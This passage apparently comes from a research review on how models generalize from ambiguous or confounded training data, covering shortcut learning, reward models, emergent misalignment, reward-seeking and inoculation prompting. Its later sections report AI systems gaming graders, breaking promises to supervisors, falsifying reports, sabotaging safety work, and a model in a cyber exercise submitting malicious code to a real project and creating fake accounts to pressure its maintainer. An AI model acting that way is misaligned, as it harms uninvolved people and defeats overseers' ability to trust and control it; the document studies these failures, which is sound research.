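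A larger dataset doesn't necessarily weaken these links. Compression and class are slightly more correlated in ImageNet-21k than in the smaller, standard ImageNet, and networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to compression traces. Models in the DINO family, which learn from images without labels or captions, were less sensitive but still affected.

The shortcut is fairly easy to weaken. Randomly changing colors, blurring images and converting some to gray during training made a network less sensitive to it and raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. In models that were already trained, adding one layer to make compression settings harder to detect also reduced sensitivity to other traces. This often improved accuracy on altered images and drawings, though it sometimes hurt DINOv2. Developers can use either remedy without knowing which camera trace is linked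 to which class.

### More data or more combinations

Sarridis and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and the amount of data, but it doesn't show what the extra data contribute. A larger collection has more examples of common combinations, such as pickups on farms, but it is also more likely to include rare ones, such as pickups in cities. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separated these two effects using simple images with two labeled concepts, such as color and shape.

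If two concepts each have n possible values, there are n² combinations. The team trained networks on k combinations for each value and tested them on the rest. With three colors, three shapes and k = 1, each color occurs with only one shape, so color and shape are fully confounded. With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on new ones.

Adding combinations did help, in three stages. With fewer than about 10% of the combinations, the networks did no better than chance on new ones. With 25% to 75%, a linear probe could read both concepts perfectly, but accuracy on new combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75%, it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. By then the networks represented a combination roughly as the sum of its parts, so that

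blue egg ≈ blue cube + red egg − red cube.

If a network has this structure, its representation of a blue egg can be calculated from its representations of three other objects. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the sums are exact and the parts are linearly independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly.

Pretrained models have some of this structure. When the classifier on top was trained on only two combinations per value, either CLIP or DINOv2 could recognize some concepts in new combinations more than 90% of the time. CLIP did best on colors and DINOv2 on shapes. They were less accurate on other concepts, and all the pretrained models improved when the classifier was trained on more combinations. Web data also leave many gaps, since most adjective-noun pairings, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent even in LAION-400M.

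A developer who wants a model to recognize pickups anywhere should therefore look for pictures of them in unusual places before collecting more pictures of them on farms.

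## Which concept do language models choose when the examples fit several?

When the examples fit several concepts, a language model tends to choose the one it can extract most easily from the text. Pretraining can make the intended concept the easier one to extract. In tests of grammar and meaning between 2020 and 2023, models with more pretraining, or with extra training to follow instructions, chose the intended concept more often. In a 2025 test of human values, however, models followed a surface feature about 70% of the time, and larger models did no better overall than smaller ones.

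Most of these experiments give a model fully confounded examples and then test it only on conflict cases, so each answer shows which feature the model used. A general drop in accuracy on unusual data can't show this.

### Grammar against surface features

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) built 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" before "a". In the test sentences, the two features conflict. The test sentences also follow different templates, so a model can't do well just by recognizing the form of a training sentence.

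The team fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They had pretrained 12 of them on 1 million to 1 billion words each. The other was the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words. Nearly all the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that fit the labels, although those with the least pretraining failed on two of the grammatical features. When a grammatical feature and a surface feature both fit every training label, only the public version tended to choose the grammatical one, and even it often chose the surface feature.

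RoBERTa therefore needed far more pretraining to use a grammatical feature by default than to represent it. The amount of text may not fully explain this, because the public version also learned from news and web pages, while the team's versions learned only from Wikipedia and books.

The default also depended on the particular features. Most of the models chose grammar over sentence length but strongly favored title case over grammar. The public version usually chose grammar even when the word "the" appeared in every sentence of one class and in none of the other.

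### How easily a model can extract each feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that which feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on how easily a classifier can extract each feature from the pretrained model and how often the fine-tuning data contain a shortcut feature without the intended one.

They measured extractability by *minimum description length*, or MDL. Suppose one person has to send another the labels for a list of sentences, and both have the pretrained model. After each batch, both train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. If the feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon becomes accurate and the remaining labels take very few bits. The comparison between two features is then

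relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature).

A value above 1 means that the intended feature is the easier one.

The first test used a small network with no pretraining and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether a sequence contained the number 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, the relative extractability was about 1.3, and the network stopped making errors once conflict cases made up 0.1% of the data. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

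They then fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older kind of network to recognize grammatical sentences. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical because the verb agrees with "teachers". In one of the 20 datasets, the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb, here "lawyer". A conflict case keeps "lawyer" but changes the verb to "wounds", which makes the sentence ungrammatical. Across the datasets, the models generally needed fewer conflict cases when the intended feature was easier to extract.

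*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen, who found that when two features are equally predictive, image networks usually favor the one a linear classifier could read better before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to language models trained with rewards. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses *availability* to mean roughly how easily a feature can be read.

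*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to predict how much data a model needs before it switches from one feature to another. The best rule needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that correct its mistakes. For example, suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 100. If the shortcut is wrong in 5% of the examples, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per example. After about 314 examples, the corrections outweigh the 90-bit difference, and the intended rule needs fewer bits in total. If the shortcut is wrong in only 1% of the examples, the switch takes about 1,100 examples. With fully confounded data, the shortcut never needs correcting, so it needs fewer bits however many examples there are.

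By the same arithmetic, pretraining could help by shortening the description of the intended rule. If the description shrank from 100 bits to 20, about 35 examples would be enough in the 5% case. If it shrank below 10 bits, the model would choose the intended rule without any conflict cases, as the public RoBERTa sometimes did. But pretraining can also shorten the description of the shortcut.

### A few hundred counterexamples

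Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of their training sentences with conflict cases. The models pretrained on 1 billion words generally switched to grammar when this share rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. On one task, the public version needed only 10 conflict cases among 10,000 sentences to switch.

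Ordinary datasets often contain a few conflict cases by accident. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that these cases can account for most of a pretrained model's apparent robustness. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the answer is usually yes. That shortcut fails on "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", which doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists". They also fine-tuned models to recognize paraphrases among pairs of questions from Quora, where two questions with the same words in a different order usually mean the same thing.

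HANS and PAWS are test sets that other researchers designed to expose the two shortcuts:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora questions | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, smaller | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, larger | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

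Pretraining, more text and larger models all raised accuracy on HANS. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs, about 0.2% of the data, in which all the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second. Tu and colleagues ranked all the pairs without an implication by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those that overlapped most. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did little better on HANS than guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. They concluded that pretraining had helped the models learn from rare examples but had not enabled them to extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data.

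This seems to conflict with the public RoBERTa's preference for grammar on fully confounded data. The results may differ because the intended features are not equally hard to extract. Whether one sentence implies another depends on grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world, so this feature is probably harder to extract than the form of a verb.

Difficulty also helps explain why pretraining helped so little on PAWS. The Quora data contain only 247 conflict cases, and the PAWS sentences are longer and more complex. Models trained directly on about 12,000 pairs of each kind quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

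Stopping fine-tuning early can also leave a model with a shortcut that longer training would have weakened, as in the logistic regression example. BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs leveled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth.

### Ambiguous prompts

Developers often adapt a language model by putting examples in its prompt instead of changing its weights. A prompt may contain only a dozen or so examples, so ambiguity is even more likely. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts with sixteen fully confounded examples each. In one prompt, every text labeled 1 was a positive movie review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The test texts included positive restaurant reviews,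 which a model could label 1 based on sentiment or 0 based on topic.

The original GPT-3 and a version with extra training to follow instructions both nearly always used sentiment. They differed on two other tasks, judging whether one statement implies another and answering yes-or-no questions. The original tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version favored the standard task. The researchers suggest that the extra training may have included similar tasks.

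The team then tried four ways of steering the models. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "positive" and "negative", stated the intended feature in an instruction, added a short explanation to each example, or swapped half of the examples for correctly labeled conflict cases. The table shows how often each model's answers followed the intended feature in the test. The "standard feature" columns leave out sentiment, which had almost no room for improvement.

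| Prompt | Original GPT-3, standard feature | Instruction-trained, standard feature | Original GPT-3, alternative feature | Instruction-trained, alternative feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
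| Half conflict cases | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Instructions had almost no effect on the original GPT-3 but a large effect on the version trained to follow them. Without instructions, however, the instruction-trained model was less likely than the original to use an alternative feature, so a user who meant something unusual would have had to correct it more.

The last row is the most surprising because the instruction-trained model scored only 51.6% when the intended feature was the unusual one, even though eight of the sixteen examples contradicted the wrong feature. A learner that made full use of those examples would have scored close to 100%. In this experiment, a short explanation worked better than examples that ruled out the wrong feature.

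Instructions worked better for some features than for others. On MultiNLI, telling the instruction-trained model to distinguish government text from fiction raised its score from 28.7% to 70.7%, and using the two genres as labels raised it to 95.5%. Telling it to go by word overlap lowered its score from 39.2% to 35.4%. The features that were hardest to get the model to use through instructions, such as length and overlap, had little to do with the meaning of the text.

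### Teaching a model to resolve the ambiguity

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) compared models with people on simpler sentences. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, and the task might be to detect either one. After two ambiguous examples and a clear instruction, people answered every question correctly on five of the six tasks. Only the largest OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close. Neither size nor feedback training was enough by itself, and feedback training made the smaller Curie model worse at learning from examples.

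Given up to 20 labeled examples instead of an instruction, the best model did better than the human participants but worse than an ideal learner, which would answer correctly as soon as there were enough examples to identify the task. The people may have done worse than the model because they were tired or distracted. But unlike any of the models, they detected negation perfectly without being told to, perhaps because the word "not" stands out to people.

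Tamkin and colleagues taught the original GPT-3 this skill by fine-tuning it on just 272 prompts from four of the tasks. In these prompts two features varied, and only the examples showed which one mattered. The fine-tuned model then matched the model trained on human feedback on the two remaining tasks, and did slightly better over the first eight examples. A control model fine-tuned on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve at all, so the gain came from practice at telling two possible tasks apart.

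A pretrained model can also help find the conflict cases. In *active learning*, a model trained on a few labels picks further examples for a person to label, usually those where its most probable answer has the lowest probability. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues tested this, mostly on images, in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022). On Waterbirds, a pretrained network picked far more birds with mismatched backgrounds than random selection would have, although nobody had labeled the backgrounds. It needed a fifth as many labels as with random selection to reach the same accuracy. Image networks without pretraining did no better with active learning than with random selection, or did worse.

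The benefit was smaller in the one test on text, where RoBERTa predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews. It needed 1.3 times fewer labels and picked more reviews from rare product categories. This approach also works only if the unlabeled collection contains conflict cases to pick.

### Values and surface preferences

In the experiments so far, the intended feature was usually a well-defined property, such as the form of a verb. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to what a person cares about. In its example, a patient using an AI healthcare assistant keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. The assistant might conclude that the patient wants clear explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors.

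Each question in the benchmark pairs a *deep value*, which people endorse on reflection, with a *shallow preference*, such as formal or informal language. There are 11 values, among them justice, avoiding harm and tradition, and 20 shallow preferences. In one example, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants for legal work:

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices | Avoids harm, gives frequent updates (always chosen) | Corrects past errors, gives few updates |
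| Test question | Avoids harm, gives few updates | Corrects past errors, gives frequent updates |

The model reads between 5 and 40 of the earlier choices and predicts which assistant the user would choose in the test question. The *deep value generalization rate* is

number of answers that follow the value / number of answers.

A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the surface feature scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5. The team asked nine models 12,000 questions each. They then repeated a smaller sample with two other prompts. In one, they asked for a short rationale before the answer. In the other, they told the model to go by the user's "underlying values and not their shallow preferences".

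| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow values | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
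| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Every model did worse than guessing with every prompt. The smaller model scored higher in three of the team's five comparisons within a model family. A model that misses the pattern in the user's choices answers more randomly, which raises its score toward 0.5. The higher scores of the smallest models could therefore come from noise rather than a better understanding of values.

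The number of earlier choices made almost no difference, with rates of 30% or 31%, as expected when all the choices are fully confounded. Results varied more by value. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, and did worst on fidelity and self-improvement.

A low score can come from reasonable predictions. If a user has chosen 40 assistants that send frequent updates, it makes sense to predict that they will choose another. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and note that values are subtler than surface preferences and do not always guide people's choices. They did not give the main test to people, so nobody knows whether people would score much above 0.3. The benchmark is good evidence of which feature the models choose by default, but weaker evidence that the choice is wrong.

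### Does it help to tell the model?

The models scored only slightly higher when the instruction told them to follow values, even though this removed any doubt about whether values or surface preferences should count. The instruction didn't name the value, so the models still had to infer it from the examples. In a separate check, the team told models which value a user preferred and asked which of two assistants the user would choose. The models picked the matching assistant 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people, so they could evidently recognize the values in the descriptions.

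That check doesn't show that naming the value would have corrected the main result, because it included no earlier choices and its options weren't conflict cases. Testing this would require naming the value and also showing the confounded choices. Si and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of instruction would help, but less so when the surface feature is a strong default.

Asking for a rationale first lowered the average score to 0.25. The rationales often mentioned the surface features, and the researchers suspect that writing these features down made the models rely on them more. The rationales were limited to 50 words, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

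The benchmark also tested only prompts, and fine-tuning a model on a value might work differently. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behavior on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions was a poor guide to how far training on one carried over to the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. The similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that two values can be closely linked inside a model even when their descriptions look unrelated. The training data did not deliberately pair values with surface features, so the study doesn't test whether a model would choose the value or the surface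 feature.

### Are more capable models better at choosing?

More pretraining made RoBERTa more likely to choose grammar, and instruction training made GPT-3 more likely to choose the standard task. In the Deep Value Benchmark, larger models had no such advantage. The difference may arise because further training teaches a model what people usually want from a certain kind of text. For example, someone who labels movie reviews probably cares about sentiment. But a model has no comparable clue about whether a user who likes careful, talkative assistants cares more about carefulness or talkativeness.

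If this is right, more capable models will choose the intended concept more often when users want something common, but users will still have to say so when they want something unusual. The more capable models should also be better at following such instructions, as the instruction-trained GPT-3 was. But the newest models in the Deep Value Benchmark date from April 2025, and models have improved so much since then that its scores may no longer apply.

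An assistant can also ask the user which concept they mean. In the healthcare example, it could ask whether the patient would prefer a specialist who explains everything or a family doctor in a hurry. The answer would label a conflict case, which would be enough to identify the intended concept if the model uses the label better than GPT-3 did.

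## Do trained rewards and values generalize as intended?

Trained rewards and values often generalize far beyond the training examples, but not always in the way developers intended. Training a language model on a few thousand examples of insecure code can make it give malicious answers on other subjects. Rewarding honest and careful answers about health can reduce cheating on programming tasks. In both cases, the model seems to pick up a broad concept it largely had already.

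Developers shape a chat model's behavior partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers, a *grader* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code or a *reward model*, which is usually a pretrained language model trained on human judgments to score answers. A shortcut in the grader can do more damage than one in a classifier, because training pushes the chat model toward answers that exploit it.

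### What reward models learn to score

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training a reward model on preference pairs is logistic regression on the difference between two scores, so confounded data cause the same problem as in a classifier. Suppose the preferred answer in every pair is both more accurate and longer. A reward for accuracy and a reward for length then fit the pairs equally well. If the reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 points for every extra hundred words, a wrong answer with 300 extra words beats a correct one by half a point. A chat model trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers.

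Length, tidy formatting and agreement with the user are familiar shortcuts of this kind. They resemble the surface features that models favored in the Deep Value Benchmark. Length and formatting are also easy to extract, so on Lovering and colleagues' account, models are likely to rely on them by default. A larger base model might help by making accuracy easier to extract too. But it can't help when raters prefer the longer or more flattering answer. Their labels then favor the shortcut where it conflicts with accuracy, and a more capable reward model may learn the shortcut more exactly.

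### From insecure code to malicious advice

A model can also learn a much broader fault from a narrow one in its training data. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with vulnerable code. Models trained this way praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

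The answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked the eight afterward because they showed interesting behavior, so 6% is probably the fairer estimate.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise in two controls. In one, the training code was secure. In the other, the assistant supplied nearly the same insecure code as before, but the user had asked for it for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect. The request changes what the code implies about the assistant, which is helping a teacher in the educational version but putting an unsuspecting user at risk in the original.

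Each of the original examples fits both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", so the two can't be told apart from these examples. To see how the request could matter so much, suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the author of the answers is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious author would slip in a flaw 80% of the time, and an honest but fallible one would make such a mistake 10% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds by 8, and after four of them the probability of malice is about 80%. If the user asked for the flaw, both authors would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 0.1%.

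Later results are less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared reliably in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one of two random seeds. The correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67, so larger models tended to show more of the unwanted generalization, possibly because they draw broader conclusions from the same examples.

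Nadaf could not reproduce the educational control in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a family of open models. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model harder toward misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7%. The failure may reflect the model's size more than a problem with the control, because Schreiber and Goldstein rarely found the effect in small models at all.

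They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced broad misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. With BERT, by contrast, longer training weakened a shortcut. But stopping early doesn't necessarily remove the tendency toward misalignment. Under hostile prompts, one model whose training was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

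### A character the model already knew

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o for the concept that such training selects. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code by training the model on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

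They then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Dreyer and colleagues used on CLIP, to compare the model before and after training. Of its 2.1 million components, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" component to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

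The team's explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. In their view, strengthening a malicious character makes the bad examples in the fine-tuning data more probable, but it also brings out the rest of that character's behavior. The same thing happened when they trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward conveys much less information than a written answer, which suggests that the model already had a representation of the character and that training only strengthened it.

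Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the harmful training. Nadaf gave the Qwen model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activations reflects who is speaking. Across four unrelated topics, these differences lay largely along the same few directions. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

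This is good evidence that fine-tuning can recruit an existing concept, but it comes from one model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model had already received instruction training, so the concept may not come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues' results make it more plausible that it does, because they found emergent misalignment in models without safety training and fitted their autoencoder on pretraining text.

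Nadaf also spread a fixed number of bad examples over four topics, which increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it. We would expect this result if the model treats the examples as evidence about a character. Flawed code alone could come from a careless programmer, but that would not explain reckless medical and financial advice as well.

The effect is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers remained misaligned. Retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. However, behavioral tests can miss the early stages of misalignment. The toxic persona component became noticeably more active when 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

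Some odd generalizations do not depend on the meaning of the training examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 that wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (the California penal code section for murder), but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. Inspecting the data for confounded features would not have helped, because a developer would have found no objectionable concept in it.

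### Rewarding good traits

If a few bad examples can select a malicious character, good ones might select a trustworthy one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They used a language model to write conversations in 12 domains. Each conversation called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and came with criteria for a good answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train one model on a mix of 5% these conversations and 95% ordinary data, and a baseline model for the same amount on ordinary data alone.

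They also trained a model in which the special 5% consisted only of conversations about health:

| Training and tests | Tests improved over the baseline | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| All domains, all outside tests | 44 of 53 | +9.1 points |
| All domains, only the tests built from real user data | 14 of 16 | +3.6 points |
| Health only, tests outside health | 17 of 19 | +11.3 points |

The health-only model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the added conversations involved programming. The gain on questions that Betley and colleagues used to detect emergent misalignment was small enough to be due to chance.

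A further control shows that the rewards mattered more than the conversations. The team trained another model on the same 5% but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they chose for this comparison, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. The conversations were consistent with several interpretations of what the developers valued, and the grader's criteria determined which one the model learned.

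Caution explains some of the improvement, but not most of it. On the alignment tests, the trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Even in cases where both models answered, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The training may also protect a model against later harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model with good traits lost 0.08 points on the misalignment test, while a model that had received no reinforcement learning lost 0.36. The comparison therefore can't show whether the protection came from the good traits or from the extra training.

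The study tested models outside the training domain, but often on traits they had been trained on. A model that learned to be honest in conversations about health was also honest more often about code, as one would hope if pretraining had already given it a general concept of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis. Their results provide less evidence about values that neither the conversations nor the tests covered.

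### Explaining the behavior in the prompt

Sometimes a developer can't avoid training on bad examples, for instance because they are mixed into useful data. In *inoculation prompting*, which Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer adds words to the training prompt that explain the bad behavior. If the examples contain insecure code, the prompt might say that the user wants code with security flaws. The developer leaves those words out when people use the model.

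This works like the request in Betley and colleagues' educational control. Without the added words, a malicious character is one explanation for why an assistant would write dangerous code. The prompt supplies another, so the examples no longer favor malice. Like the instruction given to GPT-3, the prompt uses words to resolve an ambiguity, but it does so during training and changes what the model learns.

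Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention that MacDiarmid and colleagues had similar success with a more realistic cause of misalignment, *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the grader. At about the same point in training that the models in that experiment learned to reward hack, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. An inoculation-style prompt reduced this other misbehavior.

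The unwanted behavior remains in the model, though, and a suitable prompt can bring much of it back. Inoculation ties the behavior to a condition that a user may recreate by accident or on purpose. A developer must also know what is wrong with the training examples to write a prompt that explains it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes inoculation as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalization.

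### When the model learns to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied *reward-seeking*, a shortcut available in every task with a grader. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader rewards and does that, whatever the user or developer intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that follows their intent.

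Adding conflict cases, the usual remedy for confounded data, may fail here. When the grader scores a new case correctly, the reward-seeking model also gets it right, so training has nothing to correct. When the grader makes a mistake, the reward favors the shortcut over the intended behavior. Like the carbon dioxide sensors in Franklin and colleagues' example, the grader provides the only signal that training uses.

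The team separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of artificial documents in which graders preferred one coding style and users or company leaders the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured

gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the grader opposes f.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The documents had to change the model's beliefs about both what the grader prefers and what users want. If they described only the grader's preference, a well-meaning model might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing. Teaching these beliefs through documents, instead of stating them in the prompt, made the model less likely to recognize that it was being tested.

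They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more. This increase was clear on two of the team's four main tests and smaller or uncertain on the other two. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, the gap changed comparatively little.

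The most serious result came from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It can then finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so under each belief:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
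| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the second-to-last column, the late version looks more honest than the early one. A developer who tested the model only under the belief in that column might conclude that further training had improved its values. The results under the first belief show that its honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

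The method has some support from a test on three versions of an open OpenAI model, each trained to please one group: users, graders or company leaders. The measurement mostly identified the right group. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. The team also checked other explanations for the trend in o3, such as later versions remembering the documents better, but none adequately explained it.

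Training a model to exploit its grader strengthened the tendency, but by very different amounts. On one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the open OpenAI model and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which is also open. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures don't show how often released models behave this way. However, Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in newer systems. For example, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning had mentioned.

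Pretraining may contribute to the problem. A capable model probably has clear concepts of its user, developer and grader, and the team expects these concepts to become clearer as models improve. This makes it easier for a model to learn to do what the developer intends, but also to do what the grader rewards, and only the second goal matches every score the model receives in training.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

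A model can also apply a concept correctly when answering a question but disregard it while working on a task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) describes, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

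*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed this attack with simulated tools. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the maintainer.

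After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The direct instruction therefore prevented most attacks, while the facts that led the model to give those answers had no measurable effect on what it did.

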